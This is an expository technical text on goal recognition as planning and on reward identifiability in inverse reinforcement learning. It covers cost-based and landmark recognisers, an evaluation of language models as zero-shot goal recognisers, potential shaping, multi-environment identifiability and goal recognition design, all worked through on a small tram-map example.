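Comparing c(G, O) with c(G), the lowest cost of any plan for G, would show how much the observed actions added to the person's cost, but not whether the person had any good alternative. Ramírez and Geffner had suggested this seemingly simpler comparison themselves in 2009.

The difference matters for a walker who can move only up, down and sideways, and whose first move is up. Goal M is three squares straight up, L is three up and one to the left, and R is three up and one to the right. Moving up first doesn't lengthen the shortest route to any of them, so a comparison with c(G) leaves all three equally likely. But someone going to L or R could have started sideways without taking a longer route, whereas a sideways start would lengthen the route to M from 3 moves to 5. So Δ is −2 for M and 0 for L and R. With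 β = 1 and equal priors, the probabilities are about 0.47 for M and 0.27 each for L and R.

As a result, the recogniser can guess wrong even when the person is perfectly efficient. If someone going to R starts upwards, M looks like the best guess. Ramírez and Geffner consider this reasonable, since upward first moves are more typical of people going to M. In the extreme case, every plan for a goal includes the observed actions, so the second planner run finds no plan and the likelihood is 1.

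### What the formula assumes

The method applies only when the effects of each action are certain and both the person and the observer know the initial state. It therefore doesn't cover a tram that breaks down one time in ten. The observer must also know the person's own action costs, and the method again treats every departure from the lowest-cost plan as random.

Ramírez and Geffner also point out a less obvious approximation in their 2010 method. The true probability of the observations is the sum of the probabilities of all the plans that satisfy them. Maximum-entropy IRL computes this kind of sum for routes. The 2010 method instead uses only the optimal plan of each kind, assuming it is much more likely than the rest.

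This assumption fails when a goal has many equally good plans. Suppose a goal has four plans with the same cost, and only one satisfies the observations. If the person picks among them at random, the observations have a probability of 1/4, but the formula gives 1/2 because the two planner runs return the same cost. For a second goal with two equally good plans, one of which satisfies the observations, the formula also gives 1/2, which is correct. The method therefore rates the two goals as equally likely, although the observations are twice as probable under the second.

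*Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* notes that earlier work also assumes the observer stays put and watches. But a robot that sees a person board the tram could go to the Junction and see where they walk next.

### How well it works, and how long it takes

Ramírez and Geffner tested the 2010 method in six domains, including Blocks World, parcel delivery, a hacker attacking computer servers, and meal preparation in a kitchen. For each domain they gave the recogniser 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 100% of the actions in a hidden plan, with 15 problems at each level. All actions cost 1 and all goals had equal priors. The hidden plans were optimal in every domain except the kitchen and one about students moving around a campus.

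With an optimal planner, the true goal was always among the top-ranked goals once the recogniser had at least half of the plan. With only 10% of the plan, the true goal was among them in 75% to 100% of cases. In Blocks World, which had 20 candidate words, an average of 6 words tied for first place with 10% of the plan, and 1.13 with the full plan.

The main difficulty was time, since each Blocks World problem requires 40 planner runs, two for each word. With an optimal planner, these took 20 to 35 minutes in total. A planner that accepts the first plan it finds needed under a minute, but its cost estimates were less reliable. In Blocks World, it never ranked the true word first when given 10% of the plan, and did so only 73% of the time when given the whole plan. In most of the other domains, it came close to the optimal planner. An intermediate version, which kept improving its plans for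 up to four minutes per problem, matched the optimal planner in almost every domain.

Researchers still use likelihoods of this kind. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) uses cost comparisons and a Boltzmann distribution to model what an observer would infer from a sequence of actions. *Planning as Goal Recognition* (2026) does the reverse, using ideas from goal recognition to guide a planner's search.

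### Landmarks

A *landmark* for a goal is a fact that becomes true at some point in every plan for that goal, or an action that every such plan includes. On the small map, every route to the Bakery passes through the Junction, so "at the Junction" is a landmark for the Bakery. It is not a landmark for the Library, because the person can walk there directly.

Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2019), in *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning*, use landmarks to recognise goals without running a planner. They find the landmarks by working backwards from each goal. If all the actions that achieve a necessary fact share a precondition, that precondition is a possible landmark. To check it, the software takes a simplified problem in which actions never make a fact false, removes every action that achieves the possible landmark, and tests whether the goal is still reachable. If the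 goal is unreachable even in this easier problem, the fact is a landmark. Finding every landmark can be as hard as planning, so the software finds only some of them.

The recogniser then checks which landmarks appear in the preconditions and effects of the observed actions, or were already true at the start. It also counts unobserved landmarks that must have come earlier. For example, if a person must pass through A, B and C in that order, and the observer sees them arrive at C, the recogniser counts A and B as well.

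For a goal that consists of a single fact, the *goal-completion score* is the share of its landmarks that the person has reached. The Bakery has three landmarks (being at Home, at the Junction and at the Bakery), and the Library has two (being at Home and at the Library). After the tram ride, the Bakery scores 2/3 and the Library 1/2, so the recogniser picks the Bakery.

These scores do not depend on action costs. Suppose roadworks raise the cost of the direct walk to the Library from 4 to 40. Someone going to the Library would now also take the tram, so the 2010 method gives each destination a probability of about 0.5. The landmark scores are still 2/3 and 1/2.

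The score of a goal with several facts is the average of the facts' shares. In a Blocks World example from Pereira and colleagues, the possible goals are the words RED, BED and SAD, and the observer sees the hand lift E off A and put it on D. RED contains four facts, with shares of 1 for nothing on R, 1 for E on D, 1/3 for R on E and 1/3 for D on the table. Their average is about 0.67, compared with 0.54 for BED and 0.58 for SAD.

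They also propose a *uniqueness score*, which weights each landmark by 1 divided by the number of candidate goals that need it, so landmarks that few goals share count for more. "E on D" is part of both RED and BED, so its weight is 1/2, while "R on E" is part of RED alone and has a weight of 1. RED again scores highest, with 0.58 against 0.44 for SAD and 0.42 for BED.

Pereira and colleagues prove that if the observer sees every action correctly, the true goal always has the highest goal-completion score, though others may tie with it. The proof requires that no candidate goal contains another. A similar problem arises when one candidate is a stop on the way to another. If the Junction were also a candidate on the small map, it would reach a full score as soon as the person got off the tram. It would keep that score while the person walked on to the Bakery, so the two would end up tied.

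Landmark recognition is faster than the 2010 method. On thousands of problems from 15 domains, it never took more than about 0.7 seconds, including the time to find the landmarks, while the 2010 method took up to about 1,200 seconds, which was the time limit. The 2010 method was also less accurate on these problems than in its original tests, especially when plans were long. In a domain where robots and cranes move containers around a dock, it included the true goal in only 57% of its answers even when it had the whole plan, while the landmark methods always included it.

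Landmarks work less well when the observer sees 30% of the plan or less, because few of the visible actions involve a landmark. Given 10% of the plan in Blocks World, the goal-completion method found the true word 40% of the time and returned about one word per problem. When Pereira and colleagues returned every goal within 20 percentage points of the best score, the success rate rose to 86%, but the recogniser returned nine of the 20 words on average.

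One compromise is to use landmarks to shorten the list of candidate goals before running the 2010 method. In Blocks World, with 10% of the plan visible, this reduced the time from 1,271 to 398 seconds. However, the filter sometimes removes the true goal. With 30% of the plan visible, accuracy in Blocks World fell from 75% to 47%. In a domain about drivers and trucks, filtering raised accuracy from 46% to 96% when the whole plan was visible.

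Meneguzzi and colleagues instead estimate the costs with a linear program. The program has a variable for the number of times each action occurs, and constraints that every valid plan must meet. On the small map, for example, a person going to the Library must arrive there once more than they leave. The program minimises the total cost, which comes to 4. Requiring at least one tram ride raises it to 5. The estimates match the true costs on this map, but in general they are lower bounds, because the program ignores the order of the actions and allows fractions of an action.

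### Language models as goal recognisers

Another way to avoid the planner is to give the problem to a large language model as text. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, May 2026) tested four such models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5-9B. "Zero-shot" means that the models received no worked examples and no training for the task.

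Each prompt contained the available actions, the initial state, the candidate goals and the observed actions, in a standard planning language. The model had to score every goal between 0 and 1, with the scores summing to 1, then list the goals tied for the highest score and explain its reasoning. The problems came from Blocks World and the campus, drivers-and-trucks and dock-robot domains. There were 429 problems at each level of partial observation and 163 with the whole plan observed. More than half were from Blocks World, so it influences the averages most.

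*Accuracy* is the share of problems in which the recogniser returned the true goal, alone or with others. A recogniser that always returned every candidate goal would therefore score 100%. *Precision* is the share of returned goals that are correct, so returning extra goals lowers it. If the recogniser returns five goals including the true one, its precision on that problem is 1/5. All figures below are percentages.

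| Recogniser | Accuracy, 10% of plan | Accuracy, whole plan | Precision, 10% of plan | Precision, whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 44.8 | 98.8 | 39.4 | 89.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3 | 96.9 | 27.6 | 94.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3 | 78.5 | 14.9 | 66.3 |
| GPT-4o | 44.3 | 44.8 | 16.4 | 32.1 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0 | 24.5 | 3.0 | 23.9 |

With 10% of the plan, GPT-OSS-20B's large apparent lead over the landmark method came with lower precision and more goals returned per problem, an average of 4.9 against 1.3. With the whole plan, its accuracy was slightly lower than the landmark method's and its precision slightly higher.

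Accuracy can be misleading. In the campus domain, GPT-4o scored 100% when given only a tenth of the plan, but it returned an average of 1.9 of the two candidate goals.

Across all four domains, GPT-4o was no more accurate with the whole plan than with a tenth of it. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that the model relies on general knowledge about the domain and fails to combine the observations. Its explanations often contradicted its own scores, and it tended to favour the first goal on the list. Qwen scored low partly because formatting problems often left it without a usable answer.

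The differences between the models may also reflect how much each one reasoned before answering. GPT-OSS-20B produced about 7,000 to 11,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per problem, compared with about 1,200 for GPT-5.4 and 900 for GPT-4o. The required format put the scores before the explanation, so a model that did not reason first had to give its scores without any prior reasoning. Gusmão and colleagues did not test the reverse order. The prompt also did not mention that actions might be missing. In one problem, GPT-OSS-20B gave every candidate the same score after reasoning that the observed actions could not follow directly from one another and that it could not infer the goal.

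GPT-5.4 was OpenAI's most advanced model at the time of the experiments, but developers have since released newer models. The results therefore describe these four models with this one prompt, not the limits of what language models can do.

### Benchmarks that contain one planner's habits

The tests above use plans generated by software. In *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation*, Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026) point out that virtually all recent work uses the same two collections of problems, and that heuristic-search planners generated the plans in both. Such a planner may consistently prefer some plans over equally good ones. A recogniser can then do well on these collections and still fail when someone reaches the same goal in another way.

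To measure this, they used a different planner, SymK, to generate five plans for each goal. In one Blocks World example, the goal was a tower with D on R, R on A, and A on W. They hid half the actions in each of the five plans and ran the landmark recogniser on the rest. It identified the right tower for only one of the five.

They then repeated the test on a full set of problems and varied how many of the five versions the recogniser had to solve. With 10% of the plan visible, its precision was 57% if one version was enough and 13% if it had to solve all five. With half the plan visible, these figures were 90% and 54%. With the whole plan visible, the figures were 95% and 93%, so the choice of plan hardly mattered.

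Some of this drop is unavoidable, because solving five problems is harder than solving one. The comparison with the old benchmark is also less clear than Abdelwahed and colleagues suggest. They report 85% accuracy on the old benchmark at the 10% level, while the new figure is between 76% and 95%, depending on how many versions the recogniser must solve. Their definition of accuracy also counts each wrong goal the recogniser rejects as a correct answer, so with 20 candidates, a recogniser that names only one goal and gets it wrong still scores 90%.

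The five-plan test shows that when most of the actions are hidden, success with one plan for a goal is weak evidence of success with other plans for the same goal. The language-model test used problems from one of the two older collections, so its results when few actions are observed may also depend on which plans the planners happened to produce.

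## What do even unlimited demonstrations leave undetermined?

More demonstrations make an estimate more precise, but only for quantities that affect what the person does. Even if the observer has watched long enough to know the person's policy exactly, knows the dynamics, and has a correct model of how the person chooses, many reward functions still fit. These make up the *feasible set*. Some differ only in their units, while others recommend different actions once the surroundings change.

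### Units, constants and indifference

If a person has the same reward in every state, every policy is optimal for them. An observer who assumes only that the person acts optimally can therefore never rule out that they are indifferent between all states. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, accept this limit and do not require an algorithm to recognise indifference. An indifferent person may happen to act exactly like someone with strong preferences, so an algorithm that always recognised indifference would wrongly judge the person with strong preferences to be indifferent.

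Amin and Singh also prove that multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same constant to every state's reward, leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four states describe the same preferences as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The proof uses Ng and Russell's inequalities, which all still hold when the rewards are multiplied by a positive number. Adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every state, which cancels when the person compares actions.

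Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which behavior is best here, because the process never ends. But on the small map, a trip stops at its destination, so the number of steps depends on the route. Adding 3 to the reward of every step changes the direct walk to the Library from −4 to −1 and the two-step tram route from −5 to +1, so the tram route now looks better.

An observer can detect indifference in a Boltzmann-rational person, because an indifferent person would choose all the options equally often. The observer still can't determine the scale of the rewards because, as with the 73 walks in 100, the frequencies determine only the product of β and the reward differences. From here on, we assume β is known. The ambiguity is much wider if the observer doesn't even know what kind of planning process the person uses.

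### A reward function for every choice of values

A more troublesome ambiguity comes from *potential shaping*, which Andrew Ng and colleagues studied in 1999. Give each state s any number Φ(s), its potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of each step from s to s′. Over a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted additions are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

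All the potentials cancel except the starting state's, which the person cannot change. If the run ends, the last state's potential remains too, so it is simplest to set the potential of every destination to zero.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that potential shaping accounts for all the remaining ambiguity when the person maximises reward plus an entropy bonus of weight 1/β. Three equations describe such a person:

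Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ(s, b))

π(a | s) = exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s)))

The first sum runs over next states and the second over actions. The first two equations together make up the *soft Bellman equation*, in which a smooth average of the options replaces the value of the best one. Taking logarithms in the third equation and substituting the first gives

R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

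The observer knows everything on the right-hand side except V, and the policy contains no information about V. To see why, take any numbers v(s), one for each state, and use them in place of V to define a reward function. Under this reward function, the expression for Q(s, a) becomes (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s). Putting that into the second equation gives

(1/β) log Σ π(b | s) exp(βv(s)) = v(s),

because the probabilities add up to 1. So v satisfies the soft Bellman equation. When γ is below 1 this equation has only one solution, since, as Kang shows, each application of it shrinks the distance between any two candidate solutions by at least the factor γ. The arbitrary numbers v are therefore the true values under the new reward function, and its policy is exactly the one the observer saw. Replacing one choice of v with another amounts to potential shaping.

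Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions in each, there are nk unknown rewards. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n free numbers, one for each state. In a world with 100 states and 4 actions, an observer who knows the policy perfectly has only 300 of the 400 numbers needed.

On the small map, someone with β = 1 is going to the Library and walks there directly with probability 0.73. Trips end at the Library, so no discounting is needed and the value there is 0. The table shows the rewards the formula gives for three choices of the other values.

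| Chosen values at Home and the Junction | Walk from Home | Tram | Walk from the Junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3.69 and −3 (the true values) | −4 | −2 | −3 |
| −3.69 and 0 | −4 | −5 | 0 |
| 0 and 0 | −0.31 | −1.31 | 0 |

In every row, the tram route is worth 1 less than the direct walk, so all three rows predict that the traveller will walk on 73 of 100 trips. The traveller in the last row doesn't need to look ahead, only to dislike boarding the tram more than setting off on foot.

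The second row is the true reward with a potential of −3 at the Junction. The tram's reward falls from −2 to −5, and each step out of the Junction gains 3, so the walk to the Library now has a reward of 0 and the walk to the Bakery +1. The trip to the Bakery still totals −5 + 1 = −4, so trips to the Bakery do not expose the error either.

The same ambiguity arises in the action-by-action model that Ramachandran and Amir use. The observer can infer from the choice frequencies how far each action's value falls below that of the best action in that state, but can again choose the best action's value freely.

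Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the result to continuous states and actions, with rewards that may change over time. They add another source of ambiguity, since rewards can take any value in situations the policy never reaches. If all the recorded trips start at Home and no route leads to a second town, we can't infer anything from the trips about rewards in that town.

### What an optimal policy hides, and what extra assumptions settle

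The ambiguity is much larger when the person always takes the best action, because the observer learns which action is best in each state but not by how much. The reward for any rejected action can be lower by any amount without changing the policy. With 100 states and 4 actions, this adds 300 quantities that the observer can only bound, on top of the 100 free potentials. The observer therefore has only inequalities, which don't determine the value of any of the 400 rewards.

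Cao and colleagues point out that some of the solutions are uninformative. One of them gives the same positive reward to whatever the person does in each state and zero to everything else. It explains the policy perfectly, but only by restating it as a reward function.

Stronger assumptions about the reward can remove the ambiguity. The simplest is that the observer knows the reward of one action in every state. Putting those rewards into the formula gives n linear equations for the n unknown values, and these have exactly one solution when γ is below 1. Economists, following Magnac and Thesmar (2002), call the known action an anchor. On the map, an observer who knows that the walks to the Library cost 4 from Home and 3 from the Junction can calculate that the tram costs 2. But the anchor has to come from outside the demonstrations, and a wrong anchor gives wrong values for everything else.

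Another common assumption is that the reward depends only on the state. Cao and colleagues give an exact test for when this is enough to identify the reward. Call two states linked if the person could reach either in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. If each action in a given state has only one possible result, and some state-only reward explains the policy, then the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when all the states are linked. The same test works with random results if each state has at least as many independent actions as possible next states.

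On the small map, Home leads to both the Junction and the Library, and the Junction leads to both the Library and the Bakery, so the Junction, the Library and the Bakery are linked. Home is not linked to them because no route leads back to it, which is why its reward dropped out of Ng and Russell's inequalities earlier. If a road ran from the Junction to Home, all four places would be linked.

The test also fails when a person alternates between two separate groups of places, such as daytime and night-time places. With γ = 0.9, adding 9 to the reward of every daytime place and subtracting 10 from every night-time place does not change the person's behavior, because each 9 by day cancels against a discounted 10 the following night. A state-only reward is also a strong assumption. It cannot assign different rewards to walking and taking the tram from Home, since both actions start in the same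 state.

A deadline can also help the observer identify the reward. Suppose the person has a fixed number of steps, the reward does not change over time, and the observer knows what each final state is worth. On the last step, the person weighs only the immediate reward and the known value of the final state, while on earlier steps they also consider what comes later. Comparing early and late choices in the same state therefore separates the immediate reward from the value of later steps. Cao and colleagues prove, for example, that if each action has only one possible result, the person can stay put at the start, and every state is at most d steps from the start, then d + 1 steps are enough to identify the reward up to a constant. The observer must see many runs, because the policy depends on how many steps remain.

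### The rerouted tram

Potential shaping does no harm while the environment stays the same, so a machine that uses the second row of the table recommends the same routes as one that knows the true costs. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reach this conclusion for three standard models, in which people are perfectly optimal, Boltzmann-rational in each action, or entropy-regularised. However, they find no guarantee that the learned reward will work in a new environment.

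Suppose the city reroutes the tram so that it runs directly from Home to the Library, still with a true reward of −2. In the second row, boarding the tram has a reward of −5 and walking has a reward of −4, so the machine recommends the walk. The person gets a true reward of −4 when they could have had −2. The old trips showed only that the rewards for the tram and the walk from the Junction add up to −5. The second row has all of that −5 on the tram, and no number of old trips would have corrected this.

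This is consistent with the result of Ng and colleagues, who proved that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment, because the term they add depends on where the person arrives. The rerouted tram arrives at the Library, whose potential is 0, so its reward would return to −2. The observer cannot make this correction, because they have only the number −5 for boarding the tram at Home and cannot tell how much of it comes from a potential. Recording a separate reward for each combination of start, action and destination does not solve the problem, because nobody had taken the tram from Home to the Library before and the demonstrations therefore place no limit on that reward.

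Random results make this worse, as Skalse and Abate's more detailed reward functions show. Suppose the tram breaks down one time in ten, and the average reward for riding it is −2. The reward may be −2 every time, or −1 when the tram runs and −11 when it breaks down, since 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−11) = −2. The two cases lead to the same choices as long as the breakdown rate stays the same. If the city repairs the tram so that it never breaks down, the reward for riding is −2 in the first case and −1 in the second.

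Demonstrations can determine how a person would respond to some changes but not others. The trips of an always-optimal traveller left two questions open: whether to switch routes if the tram fare fell by 1.5, and whether to use a new road that costs 3. If the person is Boltzmann-rational and β is known, the first question has an answer. The tram route is 1 behind the walk in every row of the table, so the fare cut would put it 0.5 ahead. The second question is still open. The new road, at −3, is better than the walk in the first two rows, where the walk is at −4, but worse in the third, where the walk is at −0.31.

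Cao and colleagues cite the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules shift when policy changes, so past behaviour alone is a poor guide to a new policy's effects.

All these results assume that people discount the future by the same factor at every step. Many behavioural studies suggest that people's discounting is closer to *hyperbolic*, where a reward t steps away has a weight of 1/(1 + kt). Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, show that the behaviour of such a person does not, in general, reveal enough about the reward to identify the correct optimal policy, even if the environment stays the same and the observer uses the right model of discounting.

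Their example is a gym membership with k = 1. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the results +30. From home, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person prefers it to doing nothing. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person would rather go home. If the person decides again at each step, an observer who sees them turn back can explain it equally well with a reward of −1 for exercising and no enjoyment afterwards. Exercise and its results are worth +2 from home under the true rewards and −0.5 under the alternative. The decision to buy the membership does not rule out the alternative, because the observer can adjust the reward for buying to fit. With ordinary discounting, exercise would have the same weight relative to its results at home and at the gym, so the valuations at the two places would not conflict.

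### Which extra observations help

Demonstrations in one environment leave potentials undetermined, so one remedy is to watch the same person in another. Amin and Singh let the observer choose the environments, as a psychologist might rearrange a mouse's maze or an engineer might ask a driver to try different terrain. They assume that behaviour is optimal and that the reward depends only on the state. Each environment adds inequalities that the true reward must satisfy.

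For example, suppose a person likes the Library most and the Junction least. The observer can set their values at 1 and 0 and then look for the Bakery's value between them. The observer offers a choice between the Bakery and a lottery that leads to the Library with probability p and otherwise to the Junction. The person then stays wherever they end up. If they choose the lottery, the Bakery is worth at most p to them, and if they refuse it, at least p. By starting with p = 1/2 and halving the range after each choice, the observer can find the Bakery's value to within 0.001 in ten offers.

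Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can choose any dynamics needs only a logarithmic number of environments to identify the reward up to scale and an added constant. In practice, an observer may have only a few environments to choose from. Amin and Singh show that always picking the one expected to give the most new information is then within logarithmic factors of the best strategy.

A Boltzmann-rational person reveals more in each environment, so two are often enough, and the observer does not need to design them. Let the same reward function apply in environments 1 and 2. The formula for R must give the same answer in both, so for every state and action

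[v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ P₁(s′ | s, a) v₁(s′)] − [v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ P₂(s′ | s, a) v₂(s′)] = (1/β) log(π₂(a | s) / π₁(a | s)).

The observer knows the right-hand side, which leaves nk equations in 2n unknown values. There can be enough equations when each state has at least two actions. Cao and colleagues prove that the reward is identifiable up to a constant if the left-hand side is zero everywhere only when at least one environment has the same value in every state. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this condition as requiring that no change of reward, other than a constant, is potential shaping in both environments.

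Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a test that a computer can run. For each action a, write the transition probabilities in the two environments as tables P₁ₐ and P₂ₐ, and put I − γ₁P₁ₐ next to I − γ₂P₂ₐ. Then stack the results for all the actions into one large matrix. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if

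rank of this matrix = 2n − 1.

The rank is the number of independent equations. It cannot reach 2n, because no behaviour reveals the constant. For three people or environments, a larger matrix of the same kind must have rank 3n − 1.

Rerouting the tram creates a second environment, which can settle some questions but may leave others open. After the change, a person with β = 1 takes the tram to the Library with probability 0.88, since the tram has a reward of −2 and the walk has a reward of −4. From this probability, the observer learns that boarding the tram is worth 2 more than walking. Before the change, the tram and the onward walk together were worth 1 less than the direct walk. The onward walk must therefore have a reward of −3, which rules out the second and third rows of the table.

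The observer still knows only the difference between the rewards of the two actions that leave Home, not their actual values. Walking could have a reward of −4 and the tram −2, or walking −1 and the tram +1. Every trip includes exactly one of these actions, because no route returns to Home, so adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change behavior in either environment. The rank condition therefore fails, and the question about the new road remains unanswered.

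The second source of evidence could also be another person with the same reward function but a different discount factor. An extremely impatient traveller, who ignores everything after the first step, including the walk, would take the original tram with probability 0.88. Comparing this traveller with a patient one gives the observer the same information as the rerouted tram. Rolland and colleagues find that when only the discount factor differs, the reward is identifiable under the same condition as a state-only reward. When each action has only one possible result, that condition requires all the states to be linked.

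The two discount factors also have to be far enough apart. Suppose the true reward for the onward walk is −3, and the observer sees 100 trips by a traveller who doesn't discount the future and 100 by one who does. If the second traveller ignores the future completely, the standard error of the estimated reward is about 0.4. If the second traveller has a discount factor of 0.99, the two behave almost identically, and the standard error is about 32. Cao and colleagues note more generally that a system of equations can have a unique solution and still be too sensitive to small errors to be useful. Rolland and colleagues add that the rank test can mislead when the observer only has estimates of the transition probabilities, since small errors can change the rank.

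An observer cannot infer some quantities, however many people they watch. Rolland and colleagues prove this for worlds with an *exogenous* variable, such as the weather, whose changes depend only on its own previous value and not on anyone's actions. A person may hate rainy days, but if rain lowers the reward of every action equally and no action changes the chance of rain, this dislike never affects their choices. The missing information often does no harm, because a machine that cannot change the weather does not need it to choose a route. It would matter if the machine were helping the person decide whether to move to a drier city.

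For this reason, Rolland and colleagues also ask when two people's behaviour is enough to find an optimal policy in a particular third environment, even if the reward is not identifiable. This aim is more modest, but it is more relevant to a machine that has one known task to do.

Limiting the reward to a weighted sum of features also helps. The earlier calculation used one weight for a tram ride and another for ten minutes of walking, and it recovered both from trips to two destinations. It ruled out the second row of the table because no single weight for walking gives zero reward for 30 minutes from the Junction and a positive reward for 20 minutes from the Junction. With d independent features, two environments identify the reward if and only if a matrix that includes the features has rank 2n + d. If some combination of the features gives a constant reward everywhere, the constant stays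 unknown and the required rank is 2n + d − 1. These guarantees hold only if the features include everything the person cares about.

### When the discount factors are unknown

The two-person method also assumes that the observer knows each person's discount factor, which is rarely true in practice. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the observer doesn't know the discount factors. Their smallest test world has four states, and an agent can try to reach a final reward directly or first go for one of two smaller rewards. The agent is more likely to reach some of these rewards than others.

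One experiment used exact policies from two simulated experts and varied each expert's assumed discount factor from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. For every pair of discount factors tested, there was a reward function, unique up to a constant, that reproduced both policies perfectly. A unique solution is therefore no evidence that the assumed discount factors are right.

They then tested these reward functions in 100 other environments with randomly chosen transition probabilities and discount factors. In each environment, they found the best policy for each reward function and calculated what share of the attainable true return that policy lost. For about 40% of the reward functions, the average loss was more than half. Skalse and Abate likewise found that even a mild error in the discount factor can cause a large error in the inferred reward.

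Adding a third expert removed the problem in principle, because in all three of their test worlds only the true discount factors were then consistent with the policies. Their practical algorithm did less well because it accepts solutions that match the experts only approximately. In the smallest world, it estimated discount factors of 0.53, 0.82 and 0.98, while the true values were 0.3, 0.5 and 0.95. The order was right, but using the learned reward in new environments lost an average of 21% of the attainable return. In the two larger worlds, the average loss was 4% or less. These small simulations, in which all the experts share one reward function, show that the problem can be serious but not how common it is among real people.

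### Choosing an action when several rewards still fit

Often no second environment or third expert is available, and the machine has to act anyway. A Bayesian method can still choose, but the prior then has a lasting influence. In the earlier example, 100 trips of data almost erased the difference between two priors. Data can't do this within the feasible set, because all the reward functions there predict the same behaviour. If the prior makes the second row of the table twice as likely as the first, it is still twice as likely after a million trips.

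Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose a method that needs no prior. They observe that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward function from the feasible set and then act as if it were the true one. They suggest looking first at what the machine has to choose, and how much it would lose under each feasible reward function. The machine then makes the choice x whose worst loss is smallest:

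minimise over x the maximum over feasible R of loss(R, x).

In the rerouted tram example, suppose the observer has seen only the old trips, but knows that the walk from Home costs 4 and that no step has a negative cost. The tram and the onward walk cost 5 together, so the tram alone costs between 0 and 5. A machine that arbitrarily assumes the tram costs 5 recommends the walk, and loses 4 if the tram is actually free. A machine that recommends the tram loses at most 1, which happens if the tram costs 5. The tram is therefore the robust choice, and it is also correct at the true cost of 2. If the machine may choose at random, it can reduce the worst expected loss to 0.8 by recommending the walk one time in five.

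Lazzati and Metelli call this smallest worst-case loss the *uninformativeness* of the data for the task. The designer can use it to judge whether the remaining ambiguity matters for the machine's task. If the tram still ran to the Junction, the uninformativeness for choosing a route would be zero, since the same route is best under every feasible reward function. If costs could take any value, positive or negative, the worst-case loss after the rerouting would have no limit, and neither recommendation would be safe. The observer would then need more information or have to accept a weaker guarantee.

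The method can also choose a reward function for later use by minimising the greatest distance to any feasible reward function. The chosen function may lie outside the feasible set, as the centre of a ring lies in its hole. The machine would then use a reward function that does not fit the demonstrations exactly, in order to limit the worst error.

How easily a computer can find the robust choice depends on the task. Lazzati and Metelli developed an efficient algorithm for one kind of task, estimating how strongly a person prefers one policy to another, and tested it in one small experiment. The approach is deliberately cautious, giving an extreme but feasible reward function as much influence as a plausible one. A designer with good reasons to think that free trams are rare would therefore do better to use that knowledge, either as a prior or as a tighter limit on the costs.

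## Why can several goals fit the same plan?

A goal recogniser can calculate every plan's cost correctly and still fail to identify what a person wants. The best plans for two goals may begin with the same steps, or the true goal may be missing from the recogniser's list of candidates. Even a completed trip can fit several goals, since someone who has arrived at a bakery may have come to buy bread, meet a friend or start work.

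### Plans that begin alike

Suppose a pharmacy opens on the small map, at a walking cost of 2 from the Junction. The cheapest route there from Home is the tram and then this walk, at a total cost of 4, so people going to either the Bakery or the Pharmacy start with the tram. Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 method, which compares the cheapest plans with and without the tram ride, gives both places a cost difference of −5. With β = 1 and equal priors, the probabilities after the tram ride are 0.44 for the Bakery, 0.44 for the Pharmacy and 0.12 for the Library. The Bakery and the Pharmacy would stay equally probable at any value of β.

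Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014), in *Goal Recognition Design*, measure how long this kind of ambiguity can last. They call a sequence of actions π *non-distinctive* if optimal plans for two different goals both begin with it. The *worst-case distinctiveness* (wcd) of an environment is the length of the longest such sequence:

wcd = max |π| over all non-distinctive sequences π.

Despite the name, a higher number means goals are harder to tell apart. On the small map, the wcd was 0 before the Pharmacy opened, because an efficient traveller's first step revealed the destination. It is now 1. Once an observer has seen more actions than the wcd, with none missing, at most one goal still fits an optimal plan. If the person has made a detour, there may be none.

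Keren and colleagues give the example of an airport with one entrance and two gates, one for domestic and one for international flights. A passenger can walk four steps straight ahead before having to turn towards either gate, so the wcd is 4. A single barrier reduces it to 0. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) describes a similar grid in which removing one forward move forces the person to turn left or right immediately. It also defines a stricter measure, based on the longest sequence of first steps that two plans share, for observers who need to know the route as well as the destination.

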